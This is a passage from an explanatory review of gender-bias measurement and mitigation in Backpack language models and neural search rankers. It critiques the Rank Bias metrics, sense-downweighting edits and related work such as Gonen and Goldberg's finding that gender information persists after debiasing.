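Skianis and colleagues acknowledge most of this in their ethics statement. They call the pronoun measure a standard probe of one salient bias, "not a measure of fairness", and list non-binary identities, other languages and bias beyond pronouns among the things it omits. The Chinese experiment covers one other language, but it can use the same score because written Chinese also distinguishes "he" (他) from "she" (她). A language with a single pronoun for both would need a different test.

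Text can express stereotypes about character or ability without using a pronoun. In 2024, Hewitt and colleagues trained edits against such stereotypes as a separate task with its own examples, so the results can't show whether balancing the pronouns after "nurse" or "engineer" also changes the qualities the model attributes to people in those jobs.

The sense in which a test uses a word also matters. *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala, 2022) studied vectors for the dictionary senses of words, where "nurse" the person and "nurse" the verb have separate vectors. Some senses were biased even where tests on whole words showed no bias. The paper's new test sentences for gender use six occupation words, including "engineer", "judge" and "nurse", as both nouns and verbs.

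A Backpack's senses can hide bias in much the same way as dictionary meanings, although the two don't correspond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sense of a word adds 5 to the log-odds of "he" over "she" and another subtracts 5. If a test sentence gives each sense a weight of 0.1, they cancel and the word looks neutral. If another sentence gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.05, they add 0.75, which favours "he" by about 2 to 1. Short, uniform prompts may miss this because they probably produce similar weights.

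### Turning down gender in a search ranker

The one practical test concerns search. In *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) turned the released 170-million-parameter Backpack into a ranker, a model that scores how well a passage answers a query. They replaced the layer that predicts words with a small two-layer network that outputs a relevance score. They then trained the model on MS MARCO, a collection of Bing search questions with passages that people marked as relevant or not. BM25, an older method that mainly counts the words a query and a passage share, finds 100 candidate passages, and the Backpack reorders them.

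To find the gender senses, Afzali and colleagues took pairs of opposite words, such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman". For each sense number ℓ, they calculated

gender score of ℓ = average over the pairs of cos( C(he)ₗ , C(she)ₗ )

with each pair's words in place of "he" and "she". The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so a low score marks a sense number that separates the two genders. They selected the two lowest-scoring numbers and multiplied the weights of those senses by 0.7 or 0.5, without any further training.

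This edit differs from the pronoun edits in three ways. The multiplier applies to two senses of every token in the vocabulary, about 100,500 vectors, so any text may be affected. Afzali and colleagues also assume that a sense number that separates "he" from "she" carries gender in other words too. In the original language model, sense 10 held pronoun stereotypes for many professions but nothing recognisable for "quickly", so halving the vectors for one sense number across the vocabulary probably removes a good deal besides gender. Finally, the small network after the sum is nonlinear, so an editor can no longer calculate an edit's effect from the projections and sense weights alone.

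### How the bias measures work

Afzali and colleagues measured bias with a method from Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* It looks at the gendered words in the passages at the top of the results. In the simpler "Boolean" version, a passage gets a male score of 1 if it contains any word from a list such as "he", "man" and "him", and a female score of 1 if it contains any word from the matching female list. Rank Bias (RaB) is then

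RaB = average over the top t passages of (male score − female score)

averaged over all queries. Average Rank Bias (ARaB) takes the mean of RaB at every cutoff from 1 to t, which gives more influence to the passages nearest the top.

A second version, TF, sums the logarithms of each gendered word's count. In the formula as printed, a word that occurs once adds nothing because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so a passage with a single "he" scores the same as one with none.

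The queries don't mention gender. One example is "what is the meaning of resurrect". Rekabsaz and Schedl took the queries whose results leaned most strongly towards either gender in the rankers they studied, and asked crowd workers to sort them into gendered and non-gendered. Because the 1,765 non-gendered queries were selected from these extreme cases, the bias over ordinary searches may well be smaller.

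(Afzali and colleagues print the formula as female minus male, so their positive figures would mean a lean towards women. This is probably a slip, since Rekabsaz and Schedl found that BM25 and all their other rankers leaned male.)

Averaging causes a more serious problem, because opposite biases cancel. If every top result for a query about nurses mentions only women and every top result for one about engineers mentions only men, the queries score −1 and +1 and average 0, the score of an unbiased ranker. If the overall average leans male, filling the nursing results with even more women would lower it, so an edit that strengthened the stereotype would register as an improvement. Rekabsaz and Schedl note that their measures ignore how bias varies between queries. The pronoun scores avoid this problem because they count a preference in either direction.

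### Bias and ranking quality after the edit

Afzali and colleagues report two common measures of ranking quality, both higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top. MRR@10 is the average across queries of one divided by the position of the first relevant passage. A query scores 1/3 if that passage is third, and 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten. NDCG@10 gives credit for every relevant passage in the top ten, with less credit for lower positions. The bias columns below show RaB for the top ten results.

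| Ranker | MRR@10 | NDCG@10 | RaB, Boolean | RaB, TF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.194 | 0.241 | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| KNRM | 0.235 | 0.288 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.249 | 0.301 | 0.052 | 0.065 |
| PACRR | 0.259 | 0.313 | 0.062 | 0.080 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.277 | 0.332 | 0.064 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 | 0.316 | 0.384 | – | – |
| Backpack, unedited | 0.334 | 0.402 | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| Backpack, two senses × 0.7 | 0.330 | 0.399 | – | – |
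| Backpack, two senses × 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.395 | 0.039 | 0.053 |

Afzali and colleagues claim "minimal degradation in performance", and their figures for average ranking quality support this. Halving the two senses lowers MRR by 2.7% and NDCG by 1.7%. The edited ranker still beats GPT-2, a Transformer of similar size that they trained in the same way, but the edit removes about half of the Backpack's lead in MRR.

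The reduction in bias is also modest, ranging from 10% to 17% across both versions of both measures at cutoffs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 passages. In the unedited ranker's top ten, the share of passages with a male word exceeds the share with a female word by 4.7 percentage points, and the edit reduces this gap to 3.9. The surplus of passages with a male word therefore shrinks by about one passage for every 12 or 13 searches. Bias falls in all 16 comparisons, which is mildly encouraging, but the comparisons overlap heavily because they use the same queries and the same two rankings. The results have no error bars and come from one trained ranker.

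The edited Backpack has the lowest bias in every column of the published bias tables, but the competition is weak. The four neural baselines use word embeddings from 2014, and GPT-2, the closest match to the Backpack, appears only in the table of ranking quality. Without GPT-2's bias score, we can't tell whether the Backpack architecture contributed anything to the low figures. The bias tables also leave out the strongest rankers in the 2020 study, which were built on the Transformer BERT and showed the most bias overall. Other ways of reducing bias in rankers are missing as well, such as adversarial training, which penalises a model for keeping information about gender.

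A ranker that relies less on gender could also do worse on searches that are properly about one gender, such as "earliest pregnancy symptoms", and the published averages wouldn't show the damage. Rekabsaz and Schedl labelled 742 such queries as female and 1,202 as male. These queries could be used to check for this problem, but Afzali and colleagues left them out of the bias test and don't report ranking quality on them separately.

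Another missing control is halving two random senses. Any change to a ranker will move some passages with gendered words up or down, and this control would show how much of the fall in bias depends on choosing the gender senses.

### Where gender enters other rankers

RaB counts gendered words in the top-ranked passages, so it can't separate a ranker's bias from the content of the passages. If most of the relevant passages about a subject mention men, a ranker that ignores gender will still score as biased. A cleaner test changes only the gendered words in a passage.

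In August 2026, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff ran such a test in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*. They used five Transformers that convert a query and a passage into one vector each and score relevance by the dot product. The 118 queries include "career opportunities nurse", and the documents come in matching female, male and neutral versions, such as "Why Nursing is a Great Career Choice for Women", "for Men" and "for You". Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. When the scores differed, the gendered versions tended to score below the neutral one, and the female version below the male one.

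To find the cause, Chen and colleagues ran a model on two versions of a document, copied one internal state from the higher-scoring run into the other, and measured how far the score moved. Copying the state of the gendered word already had an effect before the first layer, so the difference starts in the input embeddings. A few attention heads, mostly in the last two layers, then carry it into the final vector. (In one of the five models, the effect was spread over more heads.)

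Replacing the output of those heads with its average reduced the score differences between gendered and neutral versions, except in the pairs where the differences were largest. In those pairs, the neutral word often appeared in the query too, as in "when is a partner too tall?" These heads also respond to words shared by the query and the document, so editing them could damage the ranker's ability to recognise relevant text.

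Chen and colleagues tried activation steering on 100 documents, at the attention heads and at the embeddings. Steering the attention heads made the model favour the female or the male version, depending on the direction. Steering the embeddings reduced the difference between versions in either direction, which they say may simply be the effect of noise. A fall in the Backpack ranker's bias might also come from disruption, which makes the missing random-sense control more important. Chen and colleagues give no figures for ranking quality after steering, so their results can't be compared with the Backpack's loss of 2 to 3%.

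The finding about embeddings suggests a limit on what turning down senses can achieve, because gender information in a Backpack's embeddings can also reach the other fourteen senses and the sense weights. It is unknown whether the Backpack ranker uses that information. The matched documents would be a good way to test this, because any difference in score between two versions must come from the gendered words.

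### Gender that survives in other dimensions

Before Backpacks were introduced, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that gender associations remained in word embeddings debiased with the 2016 projection method. Afterward, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because removing one direction leaves most of the similarities between words unchanged.

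Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most strongly male before the treatment and the 500 that leaned most strongly female. A clustering algorithm given no gender labels divided the treated vectors for these words into two groups that matched the original split with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the untreated vectors. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original lean of 88.9% of them, compared with 98.3% before the treatment and 50% for guessing. Male names also remained closer to career words, and female names to family words.

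A second method, which trained embeddings to keep gender in a single removable number, did no better. The classifier recovered the gender lean of 96.5% of the words. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a good way to measure a word's association with gender but doesn't determine that association. They worry most about systems that learn from the vectors, such as a program that screens job applications and uses words that correlate with gender.

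The objection applies more to some Backpack edits than to others. Sense finetuning works mostly along the same gender direction as the 2016 method, so it changes the odds of "caring" versus "ambitious" after "nurse" only to the extent that the difference between those two words lies along that direction. Removing a whole sense deletes all 768 of its numbers, including associations unrelated to pronouns, but the word keeps its other fifteen senses.

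Leftover gender information is easier to detect in a Backpack that predicts words, though, than in an ordinary word embedding. If an edited sense of "nurse" still favours "caring" over "ambitious", "caring" will score higher when that sense is projected onto the vocabulary. The difficulty is deciding which of the 50,257 scores count as stereotypes, and then adding up the contributions of the other senses and words.

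The search ranker lacks this advantage because its final network takes the whole weighted sum as input and can learn to use any pattern in it, like the program that screens job applications. A direction that hardly affects "he" and "she" could still affect which passages rank first.

Later evidence mostly supports Gonen and Goldberg's concern. In the 2026 steering experiment on Llama-2-7B, a new classifier identified the original gender more easily after steering than before. The closest evidence from Backpacks comes from the Chinese model, where removing sense 15 from both characters of a word reduced bias less than removing it from one. This result fits Sun and Hewitt's suspicion that gender is spread over several senses.

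Nobody seems to have repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests on edited sense vectors. A classifier could probably still predict a word's gender association, because one network generates all sixteen vectors from the same embedding, and the unedited ones must still contain a good deal of information about the word. The test would need thousands of words, as in 2019, because fifteen vectors contain 11,520 numbers, and with only the 20 or 40 professions of the pronoun tests, a classifier could find a spurious pattern. Success would show only that the vectors still contain gender information. A model can represent the fact that most nurses are women without treating any particular nurse differently, so evidence of harm has to come from the model's behavior.

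### Whether pronoun scores predict other harms

Research on word embeddings gives reason to doubt that one bias score can predict another. WEAT is a popular test that measures, for example, whether male names are closer to career words than female names are. Much work on debiasing had assumed that lowering such a score would also make systems built on the embeddings fairer. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared WEAT scores with bias in the behaviour of such systems and found that the two usually didn't correlate.

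Some of the mismatch may come from comparing different biases. There is no obvious reason why a WEAT score based on names and careers should predict errors about pronouns and job titles. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) therefore built the embedding test from words in the application's test data, such as the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, and then compared the scores again.

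The pronoun score is closer to real behaviour than WEAT because it measures what a model predicts, while WEAT measures the geometry of the model's vectors. But the pronoun score covers only one prediction in one kind of sentence, whereas RaB measures the balance of male and female words over many searches. Afzali and colleagues report no pronoun scores, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the pronoun score and RaB change together.

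A Backpack makes this fairly easy to study, since an editor can set the multiplier to any value. A researcher could turn down the same senses by several amounts in the language model and in the ranker built from it, then check whether changes in the language model's pronoun odds predict changes in the documents the ranker matches. Training the ranker may change what the senses do, so the researcher would have to check each edit in both models. Until someone runs such a test, a lower pronoun score is evidence about pronouns, and the claim that the edit reduces bias in search or hiring needs separate support.
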